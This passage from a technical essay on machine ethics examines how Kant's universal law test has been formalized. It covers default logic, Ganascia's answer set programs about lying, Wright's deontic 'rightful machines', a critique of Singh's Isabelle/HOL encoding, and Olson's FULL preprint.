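Lines 1 to 3 imply that Jan does not believe Karli. Line 4 then implies that Karli gets no money, which contradicts line 5. As in Olson's version, the contradiction depends on the background fact about lenders, here line 2. It also depends on line 5, which states that Karli achieves her purpose. Without line 5, the prover would derive only that her plan fails, which is not a contradiction.

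Powers saw this difficulty and proposed adding subsidiary maxims and what he called "buttressing" rules to the test. He worried that the test might be vacuous, forbidding only obviously contradictory maxims, such as a plan to keep a promise to Jan by breaking it, which people can reject without a computer.

Universalizing does sometimes create a contradiction with few added assumptions, but for the wrong maxims. Suppose Karli's maxim is to arrive at the cinema before everyone else to get a good seat. If everyone arrives before everyone else, then Karli arrives before Jan and Jan arrives before Karli. A prover can derive a contradiction from this using only the axiom that "before" is asymmetric. The bare test therefore rejects Karli's harmless maxim, even though it passes the fraud.

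Any program of this kind is also limited in what it can compute. Powers recommends rule-based ethics partly because rules are computationally tractable, but their tractability depends on the language they are written in. In first-order logic, which can quantify over individuals but not over properties, a systematic prover will eventually find a contradiction if there is one. If there is none, the search may never end, and no program can recognize every such case. A model finder helps whenever a small example world exists, as it did for Karli's lie, but some consistent sets of sentences have only infinite models. The machine can therefore always reach "forbidden" when that is the right answer, but can't always reach "permitted". A finite list of people, like Diekmann's, avoids the problem.

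### Commonsense reasoning

Line 2 of the proof applies only if everyone who wants travel money lies. If even one of them is honest, the condition is false and the program can derive nothing about what lenders believe, even though lending would presumably have collapsed long before lying became that common.

A programmer could strengthen the line to "if anyone breaks a promise to repay, nobody believes such promises". But that is false, because people fail to repay their friends every day and other people still lend to theirs. If the programmer then enters one real broken promise, the program will conclude that no lender believes any promise to repay, and so that Karli's lie fails in the actual world, even without universalizing anything. People still trust promises when some people lie, but not when everyone does. The word "usually" would express this, but classical logic has only "all" and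 "some".

Powers's second view, commonsense practical reasoning, uses nonmonotonic logic for such cases. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* cites the computer scientist Raymond Reiter, whose default logic of 1980 adds rules of this shape:

Promised(x, y) : Keeps(x) / Believes(y, x)

The part of the rule before the colon has to be known, while the part after it only has to be consistent with what is known. So if x has made y a promise, and nothing known rules out x keeping it, the program concludes that y believes x.

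But known to whom? Karli's program contains the fact that she will not repay. If the default rule runs on that fact, it never applies, and Jan sees through every lie. The program therefore needs a separate list of what Jan knows:

| What Jan knows | Does the default rule apply to Karli? |
|---|---|
| Karli has promised to repay. | Yes, so Jan believes her. |
| Karli has promised to repay, and Tom broke a similar promise last year. | Yes, so Jan believes her. |
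| Karli has promised to repay, she wants money to travel, and everyone who wants money to travel lies. | No, so Jan has no reason to believe her. |

With a further rule that Jan does not lend without such a reason, Karli's plan succeeds in the actual world and fails in the universalized one, and Tom's broken promise does no damage. This is the pattern Kant describes, but it assumes that Jan knows how everybody behaves in the universalized world. If everyone lied and nobody found out, lenders would go on lending and Karli would get her money.

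Default rules also make the computation harder. Before applying one, the machine must establish consistency, which a search in first-order logic may never do. Working systems therefore use much more restricted languages.

### Coherence with other maxims

Powers's remaining view, coherency, compares the new maxim with the agent's other maxims. He likens this to belief revision, the theory of how to change a set of beliefs when new information conflicts with it, and cites Peter Gärdenfors, one of the theory's founders. In the standard version, a person's beliefs form a set of sentences that includes everything those sentences imply. To revise the set by a sentence s, you first remove enough sentences that "not s" no longer follows, and then add s. There are usually several ways to do this, and a ranking of how firmly the person holds each belief determines which beliefs to remove.

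Suppose Karli already has the maxims "I will keep my promises to friends" and "I will travel when I can pay for it", and now considers the false promise, which conflicts with the first. She could reject the new maxim, drop the old one, or change the old one to "I will keep my promises to friends unless I need the money to travel". Any of these would make her maxims consistent. The survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) notes that on this view a machine needs a procedure for adding a maxim to its system, and that it is unclear how this could work.

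The standard theory doesn't work for maxims as it stands, because it always accepts the new sentence. That makes sense when someone has just looked out of the window and seen rain, but it would mean accepting Karli's maxim of fraud merely because it came last. If the programmer reverses the priority, the earliest maxim prevails, and somebody who has cheated since childhood would have to reject honesty as incoherent. The program needs a ranking of maxims by moral importance, but anyone who could write that ranking would have little need for the coherence test.

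### A liar in answer set programming

In 2007 the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia published programs that apply nonmonotonic logic to lying. His example is Kant's dispute with the writer Benjamin Constant over whether you may lie to a murderer at the door who asks where his intended victim is hiding. On the usual reading, Kant thought you may not. Constant argued that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others.

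Ganascia used answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which rules can use "not" to mean "the program cannot derive this". An answer set is a set of conclusions that supports itself. To test a candidate set, the machine deletes every rule that the set blocks, applies the remaining rules, and checks whether the result is exactly the candidate set. A program can have one answer set, several, or none.

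Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, reproduces the part of Ganascia's code that stands for the categorical imperative. Slightly shortened, it reads:

wills(i, answer, lie).
wills(P, answer, S) :- wills(i, answer, S), not wills(P, answer, T), S ≠ T.
untrust(P) :- wills(P, G, lie).
trust(P) :- not untrust(P).

The sign ":-" means "if". The top line states my maxim, which is to lie in answer to a question. The next line extends the maxim to everyone, so any person P tells S if I tell S, unless the program can show that P tells something else. The remaining lines mean that people trust everyone except those whose maxim is to lie.

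With two people, me and Jan, and two things to tell, a lie or the truth, the program has a single answer set, in which Jan and I both lie and nobody trusts either of us. If we change the top line to telling the truth, Jan and I both tell the truth and are trustworthy. Wright reports that every answer set with a maxim of lying contains a loss of trust, while those with a maxim of truthfulness do not, even though here the truth leads to a murder.

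The universalizing line isn't needed to derive this result, although the result resembles Kant's. Without that line, my own lie still produces "untrust(i)", because the rule about trust applies to any liar, even if no one else lies. A single lie therefore fails in the same way as universal lying, whereas Kant's borrower succeeds as long as most other people are honest.

The word "not" in the universalizing line causes another problem. If the programmer adds the fact that Jan tells the truth, the program no longer extends my maxim to her, and the "universalized" world contains an honest Jan. Such an exception is useful for predicting what Jan will do, but it is a mistake in Kant's test, where her actual behavior doesn't matter.

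The purpose is missing too, because the letter G in the rule about trust stands for any purpose, so it makes no difference why I lie. The program also contains no contradiction. It runs to completion and outputs a world without trust, and a human reader has to decide that such a world is unacceptable. Wright objects that this turns the categorical imperative into a judgement about bad consequences, which Kant would have rejected. The objection seems right, although a Kantian program cannot ignore consequences entirely, because Karli's plan fails because of what lenders would do. Consequences should count only insofar as they defeat the purpose in the maxim, and Ganascia's program has no rule connecting trust with any purpose.

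Ganascia wrote two other programs for the same case. The one he calls Aristotelian contains a rule that lying is worse than any other act except murder. If he deletes the exception for murder, the lie is unjust in some answer sets and the murder is unjust in others. The program modelled on Constant has a default rule of telling the truth, except to people who do not deserve it. A person does not deserve the truth if telling him leads to something worse than a lie. In every answer set you lie to the murderer, but Wright points out that Constant's principle might also leave you free to tell him the truth.

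She credits Ganascia with showing how a programmer can attach principled exceptions to a rule. But she objects that the answer sets of his Kantian and Aristotelian programs merely return the moral choices he made when he wrote them. In the exception for murder, for example, he settles in a single clause how bad lying is compared with killing.

### Wright's rightful machines

Ava Thomas Wright, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, thinks Ganascia modelled the wrong part of Kant. On her reading, Kant's essay about the murderer concerns a legal duty not to lie in official declarations, such as testimony in court, and he argues that private kindness does not justify an exception. She would have machines follow Kant's theory of law rather than his ethics. The basic principle of that theory is that an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal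 law.

The universal law test requires the programmer to enter Karli's purpose, but a legal duty concerns outward conduct. If Karli signs a contract and repays Jan only because she is afraid of a lawsuit, she has done all that the law requires. Wright concludes that legal duties can be specified without the agent's maxim, which should make them easier to program. This helps less than it seems to, because Wright's own rule against murder applies only to intentional killing. Somebody still has to enter what the agent intended, even if the agent's further reasons don't matter.

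Laws can conflict. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright gives the example of a traffic law that requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another that forbids stopping in front of military bases. The two conflict when a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Kant wrote that a collision of duties is inconceivable. This is plainly false as a description of real legal systems, so Wright takes it as a demand on the people who make and apply the law, who may not enforce contradictory duties and must remove the contradiction.

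Standard deontic logic can't represent the driver's situation, because one of its axioms rules out conflicting obligations. Dropping the axiom makes things worse:

1. The driver ought to stop.
2. The driver ought not to stop.
3. So the driver ought to stop and not stop.
4. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that the driver sells the car.
5. So the driver ought to sell the car.

Logicians have blocked this result by weakening different steps. Some don't allow two obligations to be combined, as line 3 does, when they can't both be met. Others use a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything, but many such logics also make good arguments invalid. If Smith ought to fight or do alternative service, and ought not to fight, it should follow that he ought to do alternative service, but in most of these systems it doesn't.

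Wright's more basic objection is that contradictions in the weakened logics are "like icebergs around which reasoning proceeds gingerly, if at all". In a case from the legal theorist Carlos Alchourrón, one law requires the punishment of killers, another forbids the punishment of minors, and a minor has killed someone. A weakened logic can record that the court must punish her and must not punish her without implying that she should go to prison, but the court still doesn't know what to do. Wright wants the program to expose the conflict so that somebody with authority has to resolve it.

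The obvious encoding hides it. If the programmer writes "punish killers unless they are minors" and "do not punish minors unless they are killers", each rule switches itself off, and the only answer set repeats the facts of the case. Wright uses default rules instead:

punish :- killer, not ¬punish.
¬punish :- minor, not punish.

Under these rules, a killer is punished unless the program can derive that she should not be, and a minor is spared unless it can derive that she should be punished. The candidate set {killer, minor, punish} blocks the rule for minors, and the rule for killers then gives back "punish", so this is an answer set. By the same reasoning, {killer, minor, ¬punish} is another, so there are two consistent ways to decide the case.

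Skeptical reasoning accepts only what the two answer sets share, namely that a minor has killed someone. Wright prefers credulous reasoning, which adopts exactly one of the sets, because a court must decide whether the girl goes to prison. Without a ruling, either outcome would be arbitrary.

Wright adds a label to every rule to record when it has been overridden, so that each answer set shows which rule its outcome overrides. One answer set then contains "punish" and an exception to the rule protecting minors, while the other contains "do not punish" and an exception to the rule against killers. The labels also create an unwanted answer set in which both rules have exceptions and there is no ruling. A further line removes it by requiring a ruling.

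She tests the method on a shooting in self-defence. The facts are that I was attacked, tried to retreat, and then intentionally shot someone dead. One rule forbids murder and another permits force in self-defence, and the program returns two answer sets:

- The shooting is forbidden, and the self-defence rule has an exception.
- The shooting is permitted, and the murder rule has an exception.

Wright resolves this conflict as criminal law long has, by adding "unless in self-defence" to the murder rule, which leaves only the answer set that permits the shooting. In her thesis she then changes the story so that I did not retreat but was too terrified to understand what I was doing. When she adds a rule excusing the insane, two answer sets appear again, and she resolves the conflict with another exception. The murder rule keeps its general label throughout, so that a defence nobody has thought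 of yet can still override it.

The number of combinations to consider doubles with every rule that might have an exception, from four with two rules to over a million with twenty. The solver discards the inconsistent ones, but a person still has to choose among the rest. This is deliberate, because Kant gives public institutions, not private judgement, the authority to settle disputed rights. But it is a problem for a driverless car approaching the stop sign, which cannot wait for a ruling. Wright lists fallback rules among the things a complete system would need.

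*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* applies the same argument to a runaway trolley whose driver must kill either five people or one, and suggests that belief revision may suit the law better than default rules. Default rules leave the old laws unchanged and offer a choice of outcomes for the case at hand, while belief revision changes the laws themselves, as a court does when it sets a precedent. But belief revision still needs a ranking to determine which law to change, and under Wright's argument the courts would set that ranking too.

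Wright's programs also check less than Kant's theory of law requires. Kant holds that a law is just only if a whole people could possibly agree to it, and his example of one that fails is a law that creates a hereditary ruling class. If a programmer enters the law "only the children of nobles may hold office" and nothing that conflicts with it, the program will find one consistent answer set and report no problem. Wright accounts for this by requiring that the laws also be legitimate, but her code doesn't test whether they are.

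### Who writes the exceptions?

Default rules meet Olson's objection that somebody has to foresee every exception to a prohibition. A programmer can add a new exception when it turns up, without rewriting the rest. With a general label like Wright's, the rule can be overridden before anyone has written the exception.

The same mechanism will accept any exception at all. Karli could write:

forbidden(A) :- false_promise(A), not excused(A).
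excused(A) :- pays_for_travel(A).

These lines have the same form as the rule that excuses killing in self-defence, and the solver treats them alike. They make Karli's fraud permissible because she has written that it is. In Wright's system, a court would strike the exception out. A program without a court would need another test for exceptions, and Kant's would be the obvious candidate. Under that test, the exception would stand only if Karli could will that everyone who wants to travel be excused from keeping promises. To decide this, the program would again need information about how lenders would react.

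## Can a theorem prover apply Kant's universal law test?

A theorem prover can work out what follows from the way lenders react to broken promises, but someone has to supply that reaction as a premise. Lavanya Singh built a system that works this way in Isabelle/HOL for her bachelor's thesis at Harvard, and published a paper on it in 2022. The system adds about 100 lines to an existing deontic logic, including an axiom that represents Kant's test. Singh demonstrates it on a lie, a joke and a lie to a murderer, and reports that it passes all eight of her tests. But one of her definitions, as printed, seems to make the axiom forbid every maxim it applies to.

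### From maxim to axiom

The base logic is a dyadic deontic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also extended for Gewirth's argument. Benzmüller and colleagues had already made it available in Isabelle. Nothing impossible can be obligatory in this logic.

In Singh's triple (C, A, G) for Karli's maxim, the circumstance C is "Karli is short of travel money", the act A is "… makes a false promise to repay", and the goal G is "Karli gets the money". C and G are complete propositions, true or false at each world. A has a gap for a person, which the program can fill with Karli, Jan or anyone else.

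Four definitions build on the triple, here in slightly simplified notation:

s wills M: C → A(s)

M is effective for s: (s wills M) ↔ G

M is not universalizable for s: (everyone wills M) → M is not effective for s

M is well-formed for s: ¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s))

Willing a maxim means adopting it as a principle to live by, so Karli wills hers if she makes a false promise whenever she is short of travel money. The maxim is effective if she gets the money when she wills the maxim and doesn't get it otherwise.

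In a world where everyone wills the maxim, Karli wills it as well. The left side of the double arrow is then true, and the maxim is effective there only if she gets the money. So a maxim fails the test if its goal goes unachieved in every world where everyone acts on it. This is a reasonable way to write down Korsgaard's practical contradiction, and the axiom attaches a moral verdict to it:

If M is well-formed for s and not universalizable for s, then M is prohibited for s.

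Singh added the condition about well-formed maxims, which does not come from Kant, after discovering that the axiom is inconsistent without it. Her example of a badly formed maxim is "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", where the circumstance already contains the act and the goal.

Another such maxim is "When I am alive, I will obey the law of gravity in order to square the circle." Everyone obeys the law of gravity in every world, and nobody ever squares the circle, so the maxim is not universalizable. Without the extra condition, the axiom would prohibit it, and Karli would be obliged to stop obeying the law of gravity. The base logic rules out impossible obligations, so the system would be inconsistent. Singh considers the discovery a small philosophical advance, because such a principle can't guide anyone's action and is the wrong thing to test.

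She used Nitpick to check whether the axiom adds anything to the base logic and whether the two are consistent together. She first entered the axiom as a conjecture in the base logic. Nitpick found a countermodel with one person and one world, in which the circumstance is true and the act and the goal are false. The maxim there is well-formed and not universalizable, but nothing prohibits it, so the axiom is not already a theorem of the base logic. She then added the axiom and asked for a model of the whole system. Nitpick found one with one world and two people, so the system is consistent. This does not show that the further assumptions in each of her demonstrations are consistent.

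### Lying and joking

Critics of Kant sometimes object that his ban on lying would also ban jokes, since people who tell tall stories knowingly say false things. In a 1986 essay on the right to lie, Korsgaard answers that a joke is meant to amuse and doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. Singh turns this into two definitions. A maxim is a lie if its act requires knowingly uttering a falsehood and its goal requires somebody to believe it. It is a joke if its act meets the same condition but its goal doesn't require anybody to believe the falsehood.

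She also assumes that if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody believes it, which she calls the convention of trust. The argument against lying should then be that the liar's goal requires somebody to believe the lie, so the goal would fail if everyone told it, and the axiom therefore forbids the maxim. A joke can amuse people who don't believe it, so its goal might still be met.

The convention of trust is a weaker premise than its name suggests. If everyone knowingly utters the falsehood, then so do the listeners, including Jan. Everyone therefore knows that it is false, and nobody could believe it even if people trusted each other perfectly. In Kant's example, by contrast, the borrowers lie and the lenders lose faith in them. Lenders who have told no lies can lose that faith only by learning how borrowers behave.

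Isabelle proves that lying is prohibited and that joking is permissible. Singh counts it as an advantage of interactive provers that they can list the facts a proof uses, and the scripts printed in her paper do this:

| Fact | Lying is prohibited | Joking is permissible |
|---|---|---|
| The maxim consists of a circumstance, an act and a goal. | used | used |
| The maxim is well-formed for every person at every world. | used | used |
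| The maxim is a lie (or, in the other proof, a joke). | not used | used |
| If everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody believes it. | not used | not used |
| The circumstance holds at every world. | used | not used |
| The universal law axiom. | used | not used |

The proof about lying never uses the fact that the maxim involves lying. It would also work for any other well-formed maxim whose circumstance always holds, such as "When my neighbour moves house, I will carry boxes so that she finishes by evening."

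The lying proof would also work for the joke, because the assumptions about the joke include everything the proof needs. The system can therefore prove that the joke is both prohibited and permissible. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", as it usually does in deontic logic, the assumptions about the joke contradict the axiom.

The proof that joking is permissible uses three facts about the maxim, and these must contradict one another even without the axiom. None of them is about obligation, so they shouldn't be enough to prove that anything is permissible. The proof works only because the facts are contradictory, and anything follows from a contradiction.

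### The murderer at the door

The third demonstration uses the case that Ganascia also programmed. A murderer, Bill, comes to your door and asks for Sara, who is hiding inside. Critics say that Kant's test forbids lying to him, because if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing the answers and would search the house.

Korsgaard replies that such a murderer pretends to have an innocent reason for asking, so your maxim is to lie to a liar. Even if everyone lied to murderers, this one would believe you, because he thinks you don't know he is a murderer. She does not extend the argument to a murderer who tells you his plans, and thinks you should refuse to answer him.

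Singh encodes the argument with six assumptions, and again the script shows which ones the proof uses:

| Assumption | Used? |
|---|---|
| Bill's own maxim is well-formed. | yes |
| Your maxim of lying to him is well-formed. | no |
| If Sara is protected, Bill believes that she is not at home. | no |
| Nobody believes a sentence that she thinks the speaker is uttering as a falsehood. | no |
| If a maxim is universalized, and one person believes that another believes herself to be in its circumstances, then the first believes that the second does the act. | no |
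| A murderer is at the door at every world. | yes |

The fifth assumption, which Singh calls the heaviest, contains the main point of Korsgaard's reply. Bill does not believe that you believe a murderer is at the door, so he has no reason to expect a lie.

The philosophical argument depends on that doubled "believes". In *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, Alexander Pruss argues against Korsgaard that Kant's formula does forbid the lie, because a maxim refers to the circumstances as they are. On that view, the maxim is closer to "When a murderer asks, lie" than to "When I believe that a murderer is asking, lie". Bill knows that he is a murderer. If he also knows that people lie whenever a murderer asks, he can work out that you are lying to him. So how the maxim words the circumstance could decide whether the formula forbids the lie, and Singh takes Korsgaard's side in the fifth assumption.

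But the proof doesn't use this assumption or anything else from Korsgaard's argument. According to a comment in the code, the common-sense assumptions are unused because they are too weak to generate a prohibition.

This explanation would make sense in a nonmonotonic logic with the rule "permitted unless proven forbidden", but Singh's system has no such rule. It uses Isabelle's classical logic, in which failing to prove that the lie is prohibited doesn't prove that it is permissible. The universal law axiom doesn't prove this either, because it prohibits maxims that fail the test but implies nothing about the rest.

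The proof uses only the facts that Bill's maxim is well-formed and that he is at the door. Neither fact is about your lie or what you ought to do. Unless Isabelle also used a stored rule about obligation that the script doesn't list, these two facts contradict each other, so they would also prove that you may tell Bill where Sara is.

### What "well-formed" means as printed

Singh does not discuss why her proofs need so little, but a reader can work out the reason by hand from her printed definitions. Some definitions may differ in her full source code.

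In ordinary English, someone who denies that "if Karli is short of money, she lies" is only denying a connection between the two. In the embedding that Singh uses, the arrow is a material conditional evaluated at each world separately, so C → A is false exactly when C is true and A is false. ¬(C → A) therefore means "C is true and A is false", which is a stronger claim than "C doesn't guarantee A".

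A maxim is well-formed for Karli only if both negated conditionals hold at every world. Her maxim of false promising is therefore well-formed only under these conditions:

- Karli is short of travel money at every world.
- She makes a false promise at no world.
- She gets the money at no world.

She is always short of money and never lies, so she does not will the maxim at any world. The second half of the definition, ¬(C → A(s)), is the negation of "s wills M".

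If Karli never wills the maxim, there is no world where everyone wills it. "If everyone wills M, then M is not effective" is then vacuously true, like "all unicorns in this room are asleep." Every well-formed maxim therefore counts as not universalizable, whatever it is about, and the axiom prohibits it. This is why the proof about lying did not depend on the maxim involving a lie.

On this reading, the axiom also forbids Karli's false promise only if she never makes it. If she makes it in even one world, her maxim is no longer well-formed, and the axiom doesn't apply to it.

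The same problem could explain the result about joking. Singh's paper defines lies and jokes in words, but suppose the code also expresses "the goal requires that somebody believe it" as a conditional that holds at every world. The goal of a well-formed maxim is false everywhere, so the conditional is true for every well-formed maxim. A joke must be a maxim for which the conditional is false, so no well-formed maxim can be a joke. This would be the contradiction from which Isabelle derived that joking is permissible. By the same reasoning, every well-formed maxim, including the one about carrying boxes, would satisfy the definition of a lie.

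Nitpick's countermodel, with its true circumstance, false act and false goal, is consistent with this reading but is not strong evidence for it, because in a model with only one world the more sensible reading of "well-formed" would give the same result. The proof scripts are better evidence. Anyone with the code could settle the matter by replacing "joking is permissible" with "false" and running the proof again. If Isabelle still accepts the proof, the assumptions are contradictory. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller did a similar check when they used Nitpick to look for a model of all of Gewirth's premises together.

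### Eight tests

Singh compares her system with two others. One is the base logic with nothing added, which serves as a control. The other is Kroy's formula from 1976, which she implemented in Isabelle herself. She describes eight properties that a formal version of Kant's test should have and checks each system for them:

| Test | What it asks | Base logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the base logic | Does the formula add anything? | no | yes | yes |
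| Obligation universalizes | Does what binds one person bind everyone? | no | yes | yes |
| Obligations never contradict | Is it impossible to be obliged both to do and not to do something? | no | no | yes |
| Distributive property | Is a duty to do A and B the same as a duty to do A and a duty to do B? | no | no | yes |
| Impossible to universalize | Does it prohibit acts that not everyone can do? | no | no | yes |
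| Maxims | Does it judge maxims and not bare acts? | no | no | yes |
| Conventional acts | Can it prohibit acts like false promising? | no | no | yes |
| Natural acts | Can it prohibit acts like killing? | no | no | yes |

Her system therefore passes all eight, Kroy's two and the base logic none.

Singh wrote the tests and checked her system against them while developing it, as programmers do in test-driven development, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it would handle a case she hadn't thought of. The comparison also favours her design. The base logic cannot pass the first test because it cannot be stronger than itself, and both rivals were bound to fail the sixth because they don't take maxims as input.

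Singh gives a short proof that any system that passes the fourth test also passes the third. Suppose that Karli ought to repay and ought not to repay. By the distributive property, she ought to both repay and not repay. That is impossible, and the logic allows no impossible obligations, so the two obligations cannot both hold.

The third test is faithful to Kant, but whether a system should pass it is open to dispute. Wright's driver at the military base really is subject to two conflicting laws, and a system that passes the test could not represent his situation.

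The last test is the case of the sleep-deprived mother, which the logical reading could not handle. Singh argues that a mother who wants to sleep also wants to be alive to do it. If all mothers killed children who cried a lot, her own mother might have killed her as a baby, so universal killing would threaten her goal of sleeping. Here too, the verdict should depend on the background fact that the mother was once a baby who might have cried.

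Three of the eight tests check whether the system can prohibit something, and none checks whether it permits a harmless maxim. A system that prohibited every well-formed maxim would pass all three. One test of a harmless maxim, such as carrying boxes for a neighbour, would probably have exposed the problem.

### What a repair would need

Singh explains in words that a maxim is well-formed if its circumstance doesn't contain its act or its goal. That is a claim about all the worlds taken together. It requires one world where C is true and A(s) is false, and one where C is true and G is false. In symbols, the negation moves outside the quantifier:

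¬∀w (C → A(s)) ∧ ¬∀w (C → G)

instead of

∀w (¬(C → A(s)) ∧ ¬(C → G)).

Changing this line alone is not enough. Singh's printed definition of willing requires Karli to do the act at every world where the circumstance holds. But the repaired condition requires a world where the circumstance holds and she doesn't do the act, so she still could not will a well-formed maxim. Whether Karli wills a maxim and whether it is effective must both be able to vary between worlds, and Singh's code does seem to evaluate them one world at a time.

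With both changes, the test gives the right verdict on Karli for the right reason. Suppose that she is short of travel money at three worlds:

| World | Who makes false promises? | Does Karli get the money? |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | only Karli | yes |
| w2 | everyone | no |
| w3 | nobody | no |

The maxim is well-formed because in world w3 Karli is short of money but neither lies nor gets any. The maxim works in w1 but fails in w2, the only world where everyone acts on it, so the axiom prohibits it.

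The test now depends on the convention of trust. Without it, a programmer could add a fourth world where everyone lies and Karli still gets the money, and her maxim would pass.

The repaired system still could not prove that anything is permissible. Adding the converse of the axiom, so that a well-formed maxim is permissible if it is universalizable, would permit Olson's maxim of never helping others so as to have time for leisure. People in a world without help may have plenty of leisure, so the maxim fails only as a contradiction in the will. For a pass to count as permission, the programmer would have to add the purposes that every agent must have.

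To show that a joke passes, the system would also need the premise that in some possible world everyone tells the joke and people are still amused. Singh's encoding doesn't include this premise, which may be false if everyone tells the same joke.

Circumstances need a variable for the person, as acts have. C means "Karli is short of travel money" no matter who is acting, so the formula for universal willing, ∀p (C → A(p)), describes a world where everyone makes false promises whenever Karli is short of money. In Kant's universalized world, each person lies when she herself needs money, which would be ∀p (C(p) → A(p)). The goal also needs a variable for the person, since Tom lies to get money for himself. With this change, the lenders would no longer be among those lying, so the convention of trust would have to become a real claim about how people respond to others' lies.

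The definition of willing also leaves out the goal. To will (C, A, G) is to do A whenever C holds, so two maxims with the same circumstance and act are willed in the same worlds, even if the goal of one is money and the goal of the other is a laugh. If a prohibition is an obligation not to will the maxim, the program cannot forbid Karli from telling Jan a falsehood for gain while permitting her to tell Jan the same falsehood as a joke in the same circumstances. The second demonstration was meant to capture that distinction.

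Once the well-formedness condition is repaired, leaving out the goal can also produce conflicting duties. For example, one maxim might be to make Jan a promise in order to square the circle, and another to refrain from making it for the same purpose. The goal is never achieved, so neither maxim is universalizable, and the axiom prohibits both. Since willing a maxim consists only of doing the act, Karli ought not to promise and ought not to refrain from promising, so the system fails Singh's third test. The two prohibitions would be compatible if each forbade only acting for that purpose. To express this, the logic would need a way to state that Karli does A in order to achieve G, not just that she does A and G comes about.

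## Can the contradiction be derived from an agent's purpose and causal knowledge?

A logic for evaluating reasons has to distinguish lying in order to get money from lying and happening to get money. Taylor Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL), an April 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, has an operator for acting on a purpose. Olson uses its operators for causing and willing to derive the practical contradiction step by step, whereas Singh wrote it into a definition. The three main proofs concern a false promise, a murder and a refusal to help, and the false-promise proof does not need a universal law.

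### Operators and rules

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)) | Karli makes Jan a false promise. |
| Causes(φ, ψ) | φ brings about ψ. |
| Wills(karli, φ) | Karli wills that φ. |
| For(φ, ψ) | The agent does φ for the purpose ψ. |

Karli's maxim, M for short, is

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

"Permissible", "impermissible" and "obligatory" apply to a whole For formula. Telling Jan a falsehood for money and telling her the same falsehood for a laugh are therefore two maxims with separate verdicts, whereas Singh's definition of willing could not distinguish them.

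The proofs rely on five rules about rational agents, which Olson numbers R2 to R6. In words, they are roughly:

| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| R2 | Nobody wills a thing and its opposite. |
| R3 | Whoever wills something also wills what follows from it, given the background facts. |
| R4 | Willing anything at all requires certain facts, such as being alive. |
| R5 | Whoever acts on a maxim does the act in it. |
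| R6 | When a rational agent acts on a maxim, the act is a cause of the purpose. |

R6 makes more sense within the scope of "Wills", where the proofs use it. Outside that scope it looks false, because rational people often try things that don't work. Karli may fail to get the money, but in willing her maxim she counts on the lie to get it. Korsgaard finds this idea in Kant's account of ordinary means and ends. On that account, when you will an end rather than just wish for it, you regard yourself as the one who will bring it about, so you also will the means.

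R3 is a strong rule. If someone takes a night flight to save money and knows she will sleep badly, then by R3 she wills that she sleeps badly. Many philosophers would say that she only foresees it. But the test needs something like R3, because Karli does not want lenders to lose their trust. She is committed to that loss only because it follows from a law she wills.

### From Karli's maxim to a law

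To universalize a maxim, Olson turns its purpose into a condition and replaces the names with variables. The agent becomes "every agent", and so does anyone else the purpose names. A person who appears only in the act becomes "some agent". The purpose of M names only Karli, so the result, UL(M), is

∀x (Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x)) → ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y)))

or "everyone who wants money to travel makes somebody a false promise". This treatment of Jan is sensible, because she is only a convenient lender and Karli would be just as happy to cheat Tom. If Karli's purpose were to ruin Jan, the purpose would name her, and the law would be that everyone who wants to ruin a person lies to that very person.

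A maxim is permissible exactly when no contradiction follows from the background facts together with Karli's willing both M and UL(M).

### The false promise

Olson labels the three background facts for this case:

- B1: Somebody besides Karli wants travel money.
- B2: A promise to repay brings in travel money only if the person who receives it believes it.
- B3: People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

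The proof then runs:

1. Karli wills that everyone who wants travel money makes somebody a false promise. (She wills UL(M).)
2. So she wills that somebody makes a false promise. (B1, R3)
3. So she wills that nobody believes promises to repay. (B3, R3)
4. So she wills that her own false promise does not get her travel money. (B2, R3)
5. So she does not will that it gets her travel money. (R2)
6. But she does will that it gets her travel money. (She wills M; R6, R3)

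Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so M is impermissible.

Olson admits that B1 is a strong assumption but defends it by arguing that Karli can never be certain that nobody else wants travel money. This supports the claim that someone else may want it, but line 2 requires that someone else does.

### The same result without the law

B3 causes a bigger problem. Olson does not give the following derivation, but it uses only rules and facts from the preprint:

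1. Karli wills M.
2. So she wills that she makes Jan a false promise. (R5, R3)
3. She also wills that this promise gets her travel money. (R6, R3)
4. So she wills that Jan believes it. (B2, R3)
5. So she wills that nobody makes a false promise. (B3, R3)
6. So she wills that she does not make Jan a false promise. (R3)

Lines 2 and 6 violate R2. Line 4 treats a false promise as a kind of promise, as Olson's proof does. Neither UL(M) nor B1 appears in this proof. The original proof uses them only to supply a false promise to which B3 can apply, and M already contains one.

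The proof reaches the same verdict as Kant, but for a different reason. Korsgaard points out that a contradiction in the universalized maxim doesn't prove one in the maxim itself, and that Kant doesn't claim immoral conduct is contradictory. Her test picks out actions that work only because they are exceptional, and Karli's lie is supposed to be one of them. If B3 were true, no lie could ever get anyone a loan, so Karli's plan would fail whether or not it was unfair. Korsgaard objects that one version of the teleological reading "makes no real use of universalization", and the same is true of this proof.

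B3 also has the consequence that one false promise by anyone makes it impermissible for everyone to borrow travel money on a promise, even an honest one. Suppose Tom made a false promise to repay last year. By B3, nobody believes any promise to repay, and by B2, no such promise brings in travel money. If Karli then sincerely promises to repay Jan, she wills by R6 that the promise works and by R3 that it doesn't, so her promise is impermissible too.

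A small change to B3 would make the contradiction depend on B1 and the universal law UL(M). B3 could require only that nobody other than the person promising makes false promises, so Karli's own lie would not violate it. Tom's lie would still make all honest borrowing impermissible, though.

Olson does recognize that promising survives occasional breaches, as Powers observed, and concludes that the logic will need quantifiers such as "few" and "most". This would also match Korsgaard better, since she says that people believe promises only if they are "normally true". So let B3 become "people believe a promise to repay from someone who wants travel money only if most such people are honest". If n people want travel money and only Karli lies, the honest ones outnumber the liars when

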